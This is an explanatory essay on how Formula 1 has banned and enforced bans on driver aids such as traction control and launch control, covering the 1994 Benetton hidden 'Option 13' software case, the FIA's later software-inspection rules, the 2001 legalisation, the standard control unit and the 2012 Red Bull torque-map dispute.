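# How competitive sports have enforced bans on performance-enhancing automation

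## What do sports forbid when they ban automation, and who checks?

Formula 1, the top class of single-seater racing, bans traction control, a system that uses a computer to limit wheelspin. Without it, a driver accelerating out of a slow corner controls wheelspin with the right foot, trying not to lose time by using too little power or make the rear tyres lose grip and the car slide by using too much. A computer can do this faster. It compares the speed of the driven wheels with that of the undriven ones, and when the driven wheels begin to spin, it reduces engine power until the tyres grip again.

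Traction control is one of several driver aids, systems that do part of the driver's job automatically. Chess and cycling have similar bans. Players may not consult a chess program during a game, and riders may not hide a motor in the frame. Competitors in all these sports have a lot to gain from breaking the rules, and organisers have to find out whether anyone has. Formula 1 is a good first case because its governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), has been banning, permitting and policing driver aids since the early 1990s.

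### The aids of 1993 and the case against them

Alain Prost won the 1993 Formula One championship in the Williams FW15C, which had nearly all of these driver aids. *Tech Tuesday wizardry behind Williams FW15C* (Hughes and Piola, 2018) lists traction control, anti-lock brakes, active suspension, a gearbox with an automatic setting, and a cockpit button that reduced drag on the straights.

Anti-lock brakes ease the pressure on any wheel about to stop turning, so the tyre grips instead of sliding. The Williams system braked each wheel separately. Patrick Head, the team's designer, explained to Howard in *Grand designs 1994* that a car turning into a corner takes weight off its inside wheels. The system could brake those wheels lightly and the outside ones hard, and drivers could press the pedal as hard as they liked. Launch control automates the standing start by using software to operate the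 clutch, gears and engine speed.

Active suspension uses computer-controlled powered actuators to hold a car at a chosen height above the road, where a conventional car has only springs and dampers. Much of a Formula 1 car's grip comes from the air passing under its floor, so a steady height is a large advantage. Rory Byrne, Head's counterpart at the Benetton team, told Howard that active suspension was the biggest loss of 1994, because Benetton had designed its aerodynamics around particular ride heights. Head did not accept that it was a driver aid, since it "didn't do anything the driver would otherwise have done". He has a point, because no driver ever raised and lowered the corners of a car by hand. A ban on active suspension therefore needs a justification other than protecting a skill.

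The FIA had other reasons for banning driver aids. It announced the ban in mid-1993 for the 1994 season, with an exception for semi-automatic gearboxes. According to Formula 1's *Re-writing the F1 rulebook*, the FIA wanted to curb spending and answer the criticism that drivers mattered less and less. Three-time world champion Ayrton Senna was among those asking for a ban. Rival teams had complained about the cost of catching up with Williams on active suspension, RaceFans reports, and the FIA was also worried about rising cornering speeds.

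The safety concern may have been sincere, but it was not the legal basis for the change. The Concorde Agreement, the contract between the FIA and the teams, required every signatory's consent and a full season's notice for such a change unless it was made for safety. Grand Prix Engines' *Note 102* concludes that the bans did not qualify for the exception. Max Mosley, president of the FIA's sporting arm FISA, reportedly conceded that people could see a legal breach in what he was doing, though not a moral one. He threatened to outlaw the active cars in the middle of the 1993 season. Redesigning them would have cost the teams a huge amount, RaceFans writes, so they agreed to a ban for 1994 instead.

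Many teams said at the time that they would need weeks or even months to produce cars without active suspension, whereas traction control, as The Independent's *Active suspension ban* put it, "can simply be switched off". A team can switch that software on again just as easily, but once it has rebuilt its car around passive springs, it cannot quietly go back to active suspension before the next race.

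### Four kinds of rule

Sports word these bans in different ways, and the wording settles what an inspector has to see.

The strictest is a ban on having a capability, whether or not anyone uses it. The present rule on traction control, which the FIA reinstated some years after legalising the system in 2001, is of this kind. Under the FIA's *Section C* (2026), the technical rules of Formula 1, no car may carry a system "capable of preventing the driven wheels from spinning under power". The FIA likewise forbids any powered device capable of altering the suspension. To check a capability ban properly, an inspector has to examine everything on the car that could do the job, including functions in the software that nobody has turned on, and conclude that the capability is absent. That is a lot to ask. The compensation is that the inspector need not catch anyone in the act, and a team cannot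 defend itself by promising that it never pressed the button. (Benetton offered a defence of roughly this sort in 1994, after an audit of its software turned up launch-control routines.)

A ban on use leaves the equipment legal but restricts when or how a competitor may operate it. Mechanics may adjust a Formula 1 car's suspension in the garage, but nobody may adjust it while the car is moving. Teams must keep the engine in a single operating mode throughout each competitive lap, though they may change modes in free practice. Inspecting a parked car is a poor way to detect a breach, because a legal car can be operated illegally. Inspectors need a record of what the car did throughout the session, because a breach may last only a few seconds.

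Other bans cover outside information or advice. The FIA's sporting rules, *Section B* (2026), require the driver to drive "alone and unaided". Cars send a constant stream of measurements to the pits, but the FIA allows no data to travel the other way except through race control's signalling system and the exchanges that keep the radio link working. It also bans devices that only give the driver useful information. A wheelspin warning is illegal, even though the driver would still have to respond to it, and so is a display of how far the clutch is slipping. Engineers may still advise their drivers by radio, provided that the FIA and the broadcasters can listen in.

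The ban on computer help in chess belongs with these information rules. Players may own the strongest chess program and study with it, and they break the rule only if they receive its advice during a game. An inspector would have to observe how the advice reaches the player, which can be by a signal as slight as a gesture from someone in the audience. If the inspector doesn't see it, the only evidence is in the player's moves.

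Finally, a sport can limit the resources that go into development. The FIA's operational rules, *Section F* (2026), restrict aerodynamic testing in wind tunnels and computer simulations, and a separate cost cap limits what a team may spend in a season. The technical rules also include a small limit of this type. A team may race five versions of each of its own control programs in 2026, four in 2027 and three a year from 2028, not counting bug fixes. The FIA can count software versions at the track, but an inspector checking spending and simulation time has to visit the factory, or at least examine its accounts and computer logs.

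Few of these rules ban automation entirely, which makes the inspector's job harder. The driver must have sole and direct control of the clutch, except during gear changes, when the engine is about to stall, and in a handful of other situations. Automatic gear changes are illegal as a driver aid, but once the driver has requested a gear, the car may operate the clutch and adjust the engine's torque without further help. Power steering may reduce the effort of turning the wheel but may not be electronic. The FIA broadly requires the driver to make decisions, such as when to change gear, but allows the car to carry them out. Because every legal car therefore has a computer connected to its clutch, finding one does not prove a violation, and the inspector has to establish what it does.

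### Who checks a Formula 1 car

The FIA's power over the teams comes from private agreement, not public authority, as SecJure explains in an essay on the FIA's legal position. Teams accept the terms before any suspicion arises, and can refuse them by staying out of the championship. Under the FIA's *Section A* (2026), which sets out the general provisions, anyone who takes part accepts the rules, the FIA's authority to enforce them, and the jurisdiction of its stewards and courts. In its annual application, each team promises to comply on behalf of everyone associated with its entry and to present both cars for inspection at every event.

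Each team must satisfy the FIA that it complies at all times, so the FIA does not presume that the car is legal. A team is also strictly liable for what its staff and contractors do on its behalf, even if its managers did not intend a breach.

Checking starts before the season, when the FIA's technical department must inspect all the electronics and software on the car. Teams then register each version of their software before using it, and before every event they present any electronic unit that contains a programmable device. At the event, the technical delegate, an FIA-appointed official, runs scrutineering, the inspection of the cars. According to the FIA, the delegate can order any check at any time until the event ends, without a request from anyone, and has full authority over the local scrutineers.

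Between qualifying and the race, teams may do only the work on a permitted list, so that they can't rebuild a car after it has been inspected. This period is called parc fermé (French for "closed park"). A second parc fermé follows the race so that scrutineers can examine the cars in the condition they finished in.

The technical delegate inspects, but punishment is up to the stewards, a panel of officials who act as judges at the event. The FIA nominates three or four of them, and the national motor sport authority nominates one more. The stewards decide whether to investigate an incident, and their penalties range from a few seconds added to a driver's time to disqualification from the results and suspension from the next event. Teams cannot appeal against time penalties, reprimands or lost grid places. Disqualification and suspension are not on that list of exclusions, and the International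 Court of Appeal ranks above the stewards. The FIA's rules treat the stewards and the courts as separate from the FIA, but the separation is only partial because the FIA nominates most of the stewards.

Some breaches don't come to light on a race weekend. The FIA can open its own investigation of a team, call people to interview and demand access to electronic devices. A rival team can prompt an investigation by filing a report with evidence, signed by the team's head, and paying a €10,000 fee and a €40,000 deposit. The FIA returns the deposit only if it alleges a breach or decides not to investigate. This presumably discourages teams from using complaints to harass each other, but teams that report in good faith also have to pay.

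### What there is to inspect

For all these powers, an inspector has only three things to examine: the equipment, its behaviour in competition, and the inputs to its development.

Scrutineers have traditionally inspected equipment, and this still works well for mechanical parts. The FIA requires teams to design these parts so that a physical inspection can show they are legal, and it rarely accepts designs whose legality depends on reading the software. The FIA accepts that physical inspection is not enough for electronics, so its inspectors may use hardware, software and data together. Every team must run the same standard control unit, the computer that manages the engine, gearbox and related systems. The control system's parts carry seals and individual identifiers, which the FIA tracks throughout each part's life.

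The FIA uses data from the car to check how it behaves in competition. It has unlimited access to the settings, logs and live measurements of the standard control unit before, during and after every session, and only an FIA engineer may clear the memory during an event. Some of the technical rules seem intended mainly to make this record useful. The logged signals must give a true picture of what the driver did with the controls, and the engine must respond to the accelerator pedal within 50 milliseconds. An inspector can therefore compare the driver's use of the pedal with the engine's response, and an unexplained gap would be a reason to suspect traction control even if nobody had found the device. Because this comparison depends on accurate sensors, interfering with a sensor that the FIA uses for checking is itself an offence.

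Teams develop their cars with money, staff, wind-tunnel hours and computing time, almost none of which are visible at a circuit. The cost cap requires teams to classify their spending under detailed definitions, file accounts every year and keep the documents, which SecJure compares to what a company does for a financial regulator. Such evidence shows how much effort a team has put in, but little about the resulting car. A team can build an illegal device well within its budget, or overspend on a car that is legal in every part.

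## What did inspectors find in Benetton's software in 1994?

Before the 1994 season, Ron Dennis, who ran McLaren, argued that the FIA could not enforce its new ban on traction control. Early systems were easy to notice because the engine misfired audibly as the computer cut its cylinders. Newer ones could ease the throttle electronically, and one team had reportedly tried a version without visible wheel sensors. "I don't think that you should ban something you can't police," Dennis said in Motor Sport's *A matter of interpretation* (1994). He claimed that any competent team could hide traction control in its engine software, and he thought nobody would find it without the source code, the human-readable form of the program.

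The FIA relied on Article 2.6 of its technical regulations. Like the present rules, it required teams to prove that their cars were legal "at all times", as Patrick Head noted in Motor Sport's *Will the racing be better?* (1994). Mosley, by then president of the FIA, promised "Draconian penalties" for offenders, according to Motor Sport's *Benetton in the dock* (1994).

At the San Marino Grand Prix at Imola on 1 May, the race in which Ayrton Senna died, the FIA asked the top three finishers' teams, Benetton, Ferrari and McLaren, for the software on their cars. Nobody had made such checks before, according to WhichCar (2004).

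### Eleven weeks to see the code

The FIA appointed Liverpool Data Research Associates (LDRA), a company that analysed software for aircraft and other safety-critical machines. Charlie Whiting, the FIA's technical delegate, described the investigation in a report that the FIA (1994) later released in full. On race day he asked three teams for their source code and circuit diagrams of their electrical systems. One team complied and demonstrated its system to his complete satisfaction. Whiting didn't name the team, but it must have been Ferrari, because the FIA later fined the other two for withholding their code.

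Whiting sent a fax on 9 May asking for urgent action. Benetton replied the next day that it could not release the code for commercial reasons, and offered a demonstration instead. Whiting accepted on 15 May, provided the demonstration satisfied Article 2.6. Benetton scheduled it for 28 June at Cosworth, which built the team's Ford engines, then cancelled after discussing non-disclosure agreements with Ford. The demonstration took place on 6 July.

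LDRA reported five days later that the questions remaining after the demonstration could be resolved only with the source code. Whiting told Benetton on 13 July that he required the code, and his advisers saw all of it on 19 July, but only at Benetton's factory and under instructions set by Benetton. The FIA had by then waited eleven weeks. Ross Brawn, the team's technical director, later told WhichCar that Benetton had been willing to cooperate but Ford had refused to give up its intellectual property. The cancelled test is consistent with that account.

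It had lost most of that time to a test that was unlikely to settle anything. A demonstration shows only what software does in the situations someone thinks to set up. If launch control turns on only when the driver sets the pedals and gear paddles in a certain combination, a car with the feature will behave exactly like a car without it in every test that omits the combination. Inspectors don't know the combination, and a team hiding the feature won't tell them. With the source code, an analyst can find every instruction that moves the clutch or reduces engine power, then work back to the conditions that trigger it. The version of the program that runs on the car is much less useful for this because it consists of binary numbers, which people find very hard to read.

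### Option 13

According to the FIA report, the software Benetton used at Imola contained a feature called "launch control". Once armed, it let the driver trigger an automatic start with a single action. It also adjusted engine power in response to wheel speed, so it included traction control.

Someone first had to enable launch control, either by recompiling the software from its source code, which took some minutes, or by plugging a laptop into the computer that controlled the gearbox, which took seconds. The laptop showed a menu of ten options, none of them launch control, but an operator could scroll past the tenth and select option 13, which did not appear on the screen, to enable it. The driver then had to work the gear-change paddles in a particular sequence, with the car in a specified gear and the clutch and throttle pedals in set positions.

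Benetton had told the investigators that recompiling was the only way to switch the system on. When LDRA's analysis proved this untrue, the team's representatives conceded that a laptop would do it, but said this surprised them. Motor Sport reported that few people in the pit lane believed that engineers who could write such a complex program did not know how to turn it on. Their scepticism was reasonable, although the people who met the FIA may not have been the ones who wrote the menu.

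Benetton also said that it used launch control only in testing. When rivals asked why a team would test a system it could not race, Benetton answered that it had done so to prepare for 1994, in case the rules permitted the system. This is more plausible than the rivals allowed, since teams had complained all winter that the rules were vague. It explains why Benetton wrote the code, but not why the menu did not show it. Benetton said that the elaborate procedure prevented anyone from switching the system on by accident. The sequence of paddles and pedals would have done that, but a visible menu entry with a warning would have been just as safe. Whiting wrote that he had heard no satisfactory explanation for the "apparent attempt to conceal the feature".

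The team said it had left the code in place because removing it might make the rest of the software unstable. According to Howard, other teams had removed their traction control without difficulty and were suspicious. But Motor Sport reported at the time that McLaren, Ferrari and even Williams still had redundant systems in their software, and that some people in the paddock attributed this to the time it took to remove them. Old code was therefore weak evidence of cheating, much weaker than the hidden menu entry.

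Ten years later Brawn offered another defence, telling WhichCar that Option 13 was a discarded remnant and that Benetton had been able to demonstrate a "broken chain of software" that made it impossible to use. This is hard to reconcile with Whiting's report. Whiting wrote that the team had admitted a laptop could switch the system on, and that the driver could then make a fully automatic start. His report deserves more weight than Brawn's recollection because it followed a detailed analysis of the code and Brawn's reputation was at stake.

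### The verdict

The World Motor Sport Council, which could exclude a team from the championship, considered Whiting's report on 26 July. The FIA (1994) ruled that Benetton's computer system, "in common with the other two teams", had a feature that could breach the regulations. The Council had no evidence that the feature was used at Imola and "certain evidence that it was not", so it let the race result stand. "Certain" presumably meant "some", because three days later the FIA said only that the "best evidence" suggested Benetton had not used the feature. It attributed this conclusion to LDRA and did not describe the evidence.

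The Council fined Benetton $100,000 for failing to produce its source code immediately. McLaren received the same fine for the same reason, with a right to a hearing in October. (A fine of $500,000 on Benetton that day had nothing to do with software. It was for disobeying officials at the British Grand Prix.)

Whiting himself was "not satisfied" that Michael Schumacher's winning car had complied at all times. He and the Council could both be right, because they applied different tests. Article 2.6 required Benetton to show that it had complied, so any remaining doubt counted against the team. The Council asked whether anyone had proved that Benetton used the system.

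The FIA might have had better evidence. In *Getting a grip*, a February 1995 interview in Motor Sport, Mosley recalled that it had planned to seize the first three cars at Imola for tests. In the turmoil after the deaths of Senna and Roland Ratzenberger, it gave back the electronic data boxes before examining them properly. Mosley called this "the one major error" and thought the boxes would have settled the matter either way.

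Data from the team could not fill the gap in the evidence. Mike Hennell of LDRA told Motor Sport that telemetry, the stream of measurements a car transmits, "could be a simulation" and might not have come from a car at all. Rivals could only judge by Schumacher's starts. RaceFans reports that these were a major talking point at the French Grand Prix, and that Damon Hill, who was second in the championship, observed that they had been less successful since. The change could mean that the team had stopped using launch control or that Schumacher's luck had turned, and it is not evidence of what happened at Imola.

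### McLaren's gearbox

The McLaren case took even longer. In early September, the FIA charged the team with fitting an gearbox that could change up by itself to the car in which Mika Häkkinen finished third at Imola. The rules allowed only semi-automatic gearboxes, in which the driver initiates each gear change. The charge took four months, partly because the FIA initially lacked access to the software, according to The Independent's *McLaren face charges over automatic gearbox* (1994).

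The Council judged the automatic gear change illegal but imposed no penalty. Allsop (1994), in *Benetton escape penalty after 'confusion' over refuelling*, reported Mosley's explanation that McLaren had interpreted the rules differently and had not deliberately broken them. Mosley later admitted to Motor Sport that the FIA had never clearly told McLaren that an automatic upchange was outside the rules, though this had seemed obvious to the FIA.

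In effect, the FIA would impose a severe penalty only if it could prove that a team had raced with an illegal function and had meant to cheat, although Article 2.6 did not require it to prove either. McLaren had raced with an illegal function but avoided a severe penalty because it had not meant to cheat. Nobody could show that Benetton had raced with the function it had hidden, so it also avoided a severe penalty.

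### Should the FIA have punished Benetton anyway?

Those who wanted a heavier penalty could point to Article 2.6, which required the team to satisfy the FIA. Benetton had failed to do so. It had also concealed the feature, made a false statement about how to enable it, and delayed the investigators while any evidence became less useful. The $100,000 fine was trivial compared with exclusion from the championship, which the FIA said it would have sought if it had proved that Benetton used the system. A team whose code would reveal a violation would therefore have reason to withhold the code and pay the fine.

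But the Council had found a suspect facility in the software of all three teams, including the one that had cooperated from the start. If possession alone justified punishment, the Council would have had to punish all three for keeping code that the FIA had not yet ordered anyone to delete. Article 2.6, read literally, also required Benetton to prove that it had not used a system it possessed. The data boxes might have allowed Benetton to prove this, but the FIA had returned them unexamined.

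On balance, the Council was right not to exclude Benetton for something the limited evidence suggested it had not done. The fine is harder to defend, and the FIA had a better remedy, which Mosley described to reporters at the Italian Grand Prix in September (*Interview with Max Mosley*, Heathcote, 1994). If a team had not supplied its code by the first day of practice, the FIA would tell the stewards it was not satisfied, and the car would not leave the pit lane. Mosley conceded that the FIA should arguably have done this straight after Imola. Holding a car back requires no finding of guilt, and it means that delay hurts the team instead of the investigators.

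### The order of 27 July

The day after the hearing, Whiting sent every team new requirements, which the FIA (1994) published. Most of them addressed difficulties he had just encountered.

Before the German Grand Prix that weekend, each team had to state whether its computers contained any feature that might break the rules, such as traction control or an automatic start. If it had disabled such a feature, it had to explain precisely how. Benetton's representatives had professed surprise at what their own software could do, which would be harder after a formal declaration. Teams also had to declare anything they were unsure about so that the FIA could rule on it. They could therefore no longer defend future breaches as honest misinterpretations of the rules, though McLaren could still use that defence in September because its breach dated from May.

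Teams could keep disabled features until the Belgian Grand Prix on 28 August and then had to remove them. From the Italian Grand Prix two weeks later, the FIA would assume that any such feature it found was "there to be used". Inspectors would only have to find the feature on the car, rather than reconstruct what had happened in a few seconds at the start of a race months earlier. Such a rule can punish an honest team for old code that it forgot to delete. The declaration and the month's grace reduced that risk by giving each team a reason to search its own software and time to clean it up.

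The order required teams to show that they had loaded nothing illegal into volatile memory, because a mechanic could otherwise reload on the grid a feature that had been deleted from the permanent program. Volatile memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, so evidence could disappear before anyone examined it. Erasing evidence this way was simpler than using code designed to destroy parts of itself, which Hennell had told Motor Sport was harder to write than people imagined and dangerous in a car travelling at 200 mph.

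If the FIA investigated a car, the team had to hand over all its source code, including the code for communications programs and for any external equipment connected to the car on the grid, such as a laptop like the one whose menu had concealed option 13. The team also had to hand over the compilers, linkage programs and libraries that turn source code into a working program. Investigators could then build the program themselves and compare it with what was on the car, in case the team had shown them clean source code but raced with something else.

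For this comparison, inspectors needed to know what software was on the car. After Imola, the FIA had returned the computer boxes and had to rely on Benetton to produce the right code weeks later. By the Hungarian Grand Prix on 14 August, teams had to make their computers readable without damage and give each program a unique version number that matched its source code. An inspector could then copy the software at the circuit and match it to a particular set of source files.

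Teams had to comply with requests immediately and before the next race, which prevented another eleven weeks of correspondence. Experts could keep the code for several days and examine it in an independent laboratory. A team could ask them to work at its own premises instead, but the FIA would now set the conditions. In any second investigation, the team also had to provide the code from the first investigation so that analysts could see what the team had changed.

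To answer the confidentiality objection that had caused most of the delay, the FIA promised to keep what it learned secret, except where it needed to disclose something to check compliance or decide a penalty, and to give access to no outside agency except LDRA. The order justified trusting LDRA by noting that it already handled valuable and sensitive software for other clients. In September, Mosley added in *Interview with Max Mosley* that LDRA and other consultants would sign contracts to speak only to the FIA. He advised any manufacturer that still thought its code too secret to show not to bring that code to a Formula 1 race.

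In February 1995 some teams were still reluctant to hand over details of chips that belonged to other companies, but Mosley told Motor Sport that the FIA "cannot give in". He compared the new procedure to fuel testing. Inspectors would approve a program in advance and would then only have to check at the circuit that the car was running the same one. This suited the FIA, which had far fewer people than the teams, some of which employed up to 200. He thought it also removed the need for an FIA recorder on every car, which would have required many more staff.

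The method still depended on analysts recognising an illegal function in the code. Benetton had labelled its system "launch control", but Dennis had warned before the season of less conspicuous engine-management software with an effect comparable to traction control. Even if a team declared and numbered such a program and handed over every line, the FIA would still have to decide whether a routine that reduced power in certain conditions was meant to protect the engine or to stop the wheels from spinning. Seven years later the FIA gave up policing the distinction and made traction control legal again.

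## Why did Formula 1 abandon two bans, and how did it restore one?

After 1994, the FIA could demand to read any line of software on a Formula 1 car. Over the next seven years, its inspectors and the teams' engineers spent thousands of hours checking control code line by line, according to Wright's *All change!* (2001). Accusations of cheating continued, and in 2001 the FIA made traction control legal again. It restored the ban for 2008 with the same wording, but by then it had taken control of the computer on which teams had been suspected of cheating. In 2016, the FIA also dropped most of a second ban, on coaching drivers by radio, and has not restored it.

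### Traction control or a driveable engine?

Each team or its engine supplier wrote its own control software. Ordinary traction control compares wheel speeds, and an inspector can look for that comparison in the code. But, as Wright explained, a team can detect wheelspin from engine speed instead, which every engine computer has to measure anyway. If the engine is gaining speed faster than the car could accelerate in that gear, the rear wheels must be spinning.

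The computer could then reduce power through functions that the car needed for other reasons. A rev limiter, for example, protects the engine by cutting ignition or fuel when the engine turns too fast. The favoured form of traction control in the early 1990s worked in much the same way, by disabling the spark in some cylinders. Howard described the Williams version in a note to Malsher's *Farewell to crossed arms*, which Motor Sport printed in March 2001. It was very simple, and Patrick Head recalled that the software had taken 15 minutes to write. Such a small function is hard to find in an engine program.

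The FIA tried to block these routes through its technical rules for the 2000 season. The *Reglement Technique Formule Un* (2000) required the throttles to follow the driver's pedal in a fixed relationship, and the ignition and fuel settings to follow engine speed and throttle position. The rules needed some exceptions, so the link between pedal and throttle could change when the engine was idling or close to stalling, during gear changes, and when the car was held to the pit-lane speed limit. Rev limits could vary with conditions if they stayed well above the engine speed that produced peak power. The FIA also refused to approve any software capable of breaking the rules, even if the team could disable the offending part, so Benetton's defence of option 13 would no longer have worked.

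Some code was hard to classify. A team might smooth the engine's output so that the engine did not pick up speed too quickly in the lower gears. Wright asked whether this was traction control or just a way of making the engine more "drivable". The answer isn't obvious, because a drivable engine is one that doesn't spin the wheels unexpectedly. The FIA had to rule on such features one at a time. Wright thought the biggest problem was that some teams believed their rivals had got away with more than they had themselves.

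### The team Mosley would not name

At Imola on 7 April 2000, Mosley announced that a leading team had raced an illegal car the year before. The FIA had found out during a routine winter audit, according to Reuters' *Formula One Team Cheated Last Season, Says Mosley* (2000). Mosley would not name the team and admitted that the FIA lacked complete proof. But in Autosport's *Mosley* (2000), he insisted that the breach was "not a question of interpreting the rules" and that something had escaped detection. He did not think it had materially affected the championship. He was more worried about a culture of cheating in which "even the completely honest man has to cheat to be competitive".

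The FIA published no evidence and named nobody, so the announcement proves little about any particular team, but it does show that the FIA had lost confidence in its own approvals. Wright reported that in 2000 the FIA also received evidence of techniques already used in Formula 1 to hide what control code did or to erase the code afterwards. The FIA's own analyst had said in 1994 that self-destroying code was harder to write than people imagined, but by 2000 someone had apparently written it.

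The FIA responded by restricting the data the engine computer received. Atlas F1's *Speed Limiters Not Banned* (2000) lists the measures for that month's British Grand Prix, on which the FIA told the teams it was "not seeking opinions or making proposals". The speed limiter could use sensors only on the front wheels, which the engine does not drive, so they could not reveal wheelspin. Engine speed had to come from a single crankshaft sensor whose signal was filtered at an FIA-approved frequency, presumably to blur the sudden jump that a spinning wheel produces. Mosley had suspected teams of using their pit-lane limiters as launch control, so the FIA first planned to ban the limiters, but it then allowed them with a limit below 50 mph fixed in the code. Each team could introduce only one new software version per event.

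These restrictions also made legitimate engines perform worse, which conflicted with car manufacturers' reasons for entering Formula 1. Mario Illien, whose company Ilmor built the Mercedes engines, complained to Wright that he was now feeding fuel through "an extremely expensive carburetor", with poor throttle response and high fuel consumption.

### Legal again

Late in 2000 the teams' technical directors unanimously proposed lifting the restrictions on engine and gearbox electronics. Ferrari then voted against the plan in the Formula 1 Commission, as did Prost, Sauber and Minardi, which all had ties to it. Ferrari said it lacked the time to develop a system. Its rivals suspected that it already had the best legal substitute for traction control and wanted to keep the advantage. *Traction control returns; but it's not quite as simple as that* (2000) describes the compromise, which was to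 lift the restrictions from the Spanish Grand Prix, the fifth race of 2001. Mosley made his agreement conditional on a programme of safety electronics.

When the FIA confirmed the change in February 2001, Mosley said he still opposed traction control but that "one or two teams" had broken the rules in some races the previous year, according to Reuters' *Traction Control Clears Final Hurdle* (2001). He gave Malsher two reasons for lifting the ban. The first was that the FIA could not easily be certain what the electronics on each car were doing. The second was that, even with perfect knowledge, people would disagree about whether a given system was traction control or a way to make the engine more driveable. He had considered a standard control unit that only the FIA could access, but rejected it because it would make Formula 1 too much like Formula 3000, a junior series with identical cars,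 and would stop the manufacturers from working on engine electronics.

So the FIA based its new rules on what its inspectors could check. Teams could now automate the throttle, clutch and gear changes, and the driver only had to tell the car to leave the start line. Powered brakes remained illegal. Wright pointed out that inspectors could check this ban, unlike the old one, by looking for an actuator with a wire or hydraulic hose leading to it. The FIA also kept a ban on devices that detected the start lights, so drivers still had to react to the lights themselves.

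Most of the objections were about skill. "Throttle control is the art of the racing driver," Jenson Button told Tremayne (2001), in *Slip sliding away*. Niki Lauda, a three-time champion, said that traction control favoured people who could not drive a racing car. The best evidence for this view came from Riccardo Patrese, who had driven for Williams with and without the system. He told Malsher that in 1991 he was slightly faster than his team-mate Nigel Mansell out of slow corners because he handled the throttle better, and that he lost this advantage when Williams fitted traction control in 1992. Patrese was describing his own talent, and the 1992 car had also gained active suspension, but his account is specific and concerns slow corners, where one would expect the effect. Head added that traction control made tyres last longer, so smooth drivers would lose a second advantage.

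Yet Lauda and Head both accepted the decision. Lauda conceded that "the policing problem is a serious one", and Head preferred traction control for everyone to a season in which people suspected every winner. The FIA's critics also tended to overlook what the ban cost teams. A team owner told Tremayne that an undisguised traction control system needed a couple of wheel sensors, some wire and a program, and might cost £10,000. The legal imitations were far more complicated, and teams had been spending more on getting round the ban than the device would have cost them.

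### Mosley changes his mind

In January 2003 the FIA told the teams that it would ban traction control, launch control and fully automatic gearboxes, with a possible exemption for that season and "absolute enforcement in 2004", as *FIA announces radical changes for F1* reports. In Autosport's *F1 shake-up*, Mosley now denied that the old ban had been unenforceable, saying "We never believed that." He argued that the systems did not work when they became legal in 2001, so the teams could not have been using them before.

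This is hard to reconcile with his statement two years earlier that it was impossible to be certain teams were obeying the rules. The inference is also not strong. Early failures suggest that most teams had no complete launch system ready. They don't rule out that a team had been getting some of the benefit from a modified rev limiter, because a new, fully automatic system could fail on a car whose older, cruder one had worked well enough.

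Mosley's second argument was better. The teams had themselves proposed a rule requiring them to show by physical inspection alone that a car was legal. Physical inspection can't reveal what software does, so Mosley reasoned that a team would need "something like a standard ECU", the FIA's term for a control unit that every team must use, to prove that it had no traction control.

He got only part of what he wanted in 2004. Launch control and fully automatic gearboxes became illegal that year, but traction control stayed legal until the end of 2007. While teams still used their own computers, launch control was probably easier to police than traction control, because it has to control the clutch as well as the engine and runs for only a few seconds at a predictable time.

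The manufacturers had resisted a standard unit and defended traction control as a technology with some relevance to ordinary cars. RaceFans reported in 2007 that the FIA won their consent by letting them develop their engines more than its planned freeze on engine design would have allowed. The new ban reused the wording of the 2000 rules, which the FIA had been unable to enforce. *Traction control banned from 2008* (2007) quotes that wording, which covers systems capable of preventing wheelspin or of compensating for "excessive throttle demand by the driver".

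### Taking over the computer

The FIA gave the contract for the unit to McLaren's electronics company, working with Microsoft. McLaren's sister company would therefore supply the computer to all of McLaren's rivals, and a RaceFans reader immediately asked how the FIA would stop McLaren from getting a head start. F1 Chronicle's *The FIA Standard ECU* names McLaren Applied Technologies as the supplier through the hybrid era and into 2026.

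The April version of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Technical Regulations* (2026) requires the standard unit to control the engine, fuel system, transmission, brakes and adjustable bodywork, along with all their actuators. The unit may run only FIA-approved software, and teams may connect it to sensors and actuators only as the FIA specifies. The FIA must also approve every control sensor and actuator, and nobody may take one apart.

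Teams still write some of the code. They may run their own control applications, inside or outside the standard unit, once the FIA has homologated (formally approved) each one. Separate allowances cover the team's applications, the engine's and the hybrid system's. The FIA must be able to identify the exact software version loaded on every reprogrammable device, and it counts a version as used when the timing transponder shows that the car has left the pit lane.

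A team that wanted secret traction control would need a signal that the wheels were spinning, a program to act on it and a way to reduce the engine's power. The obvious method, hiding a second computer in the car, would break the rules, because that computer could not lawfully command the engine and the FIA must approve any electronic component in the control wiring. Teams also carry their own data systems, which the FIA requires to be electrically isolated from the controls. It does not accept a magnetic or optical link as isolation.

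The log makes deception even harder, because a cheat would have to leave no trace in it. Before a race, each team must set the unit to record for at least two and a quarter hours without filling its memory. Each pedal, paddle or switch normally connects to a single input on the unit.

For race starts, the FIA has gone further and set a numerical limit instead of relying on arguments about a system's purpose. The clutch must use a controller built into the standard unit, which converts the position of the driver's paddle into a torque at the rear axle by a fixed formula. A sensor measures the torque the car delivers, and the two figures may differ by no more than 150 newton-metres, about 3% of the range, except during the first 85 milliseconds of the launch. Wright had asked in 2001 what degree of clutch optimisation constitutes launch control, and this limit gives a numerical answer. For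 a short period after the start, the unit also freezes or disables some engine and transmission functions.

### Red Bull's torque maps

The standard unit dealt with Mosley's first problem, finding out what the electronics were doing, but a dispute in July 2012 showed how much of his second problem remained.

An engine's torque map is a table that sets how much turning force the engine should produce for each combination of pedal position and engine speed. At the German Grand Prix, the FIA's technical delegate, Jo Bauer, examined the maps on both Red Bull cars. In a report that the FIA published in *Red Bull avoid sanction* (2012), he wrote that the maximum torque in the middle of the engine's speed range was "significantly less" than at earlier events. He concluded that the engines could deliver more torque than the map specified, in breach of Article 5.5.3.

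Teams had two reasons to reduce torque. An engine that produces less torque in the middle of its range is gentler on the rear tyres as the car leaves a corner, which Autosport described as "a traction control-style effect". The second reason was aerodynamic. The FIA had written the article to stop teams from using exhaust gas to generate grip when the driver was off the throttle, and Bauer thought the new maps would alter the airflow.

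Article 5.5.3, quoted in Sky Sports' *Red Bull cleared by stewards*, required a fully pressed pedal to demand at least "the maximum engine torque at the measured engine speed". The article did not say how to establish that maximum. If it is whatever the current engine map allows, a team can lower it and still comply, because a fully pressed pedal still demands all the torque the map allows. Red Bull presumably argued something like this. The stewards did not accept all the team's arguments, but they decided that the map was legal "as the regulation is written" and took no action. *FIA mapping clarification will mean Red Bull changes* (2012) suggests that they had little choice, because they had only a few hours before the race to rule on a complex matter.

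Even so, the case differed greatly from Benetton's. In 1994 the FIA waited eleven weeks to see the code and never established what the car had done at Imola. In the Red Bull case, Bauer had the maps during the race weekend and could compare them with those from previous events. The only dispute was whether the facts amounted to a breach. The Independent's *FIA closes Red Bull loophole* reported that the FIA settled this within days by making each team submit a baseline map for approval and allowing later maps to differ from it by no more than 2%. Inspectors could then check a map by subtracting one table from another, without having to decide what the map was for.

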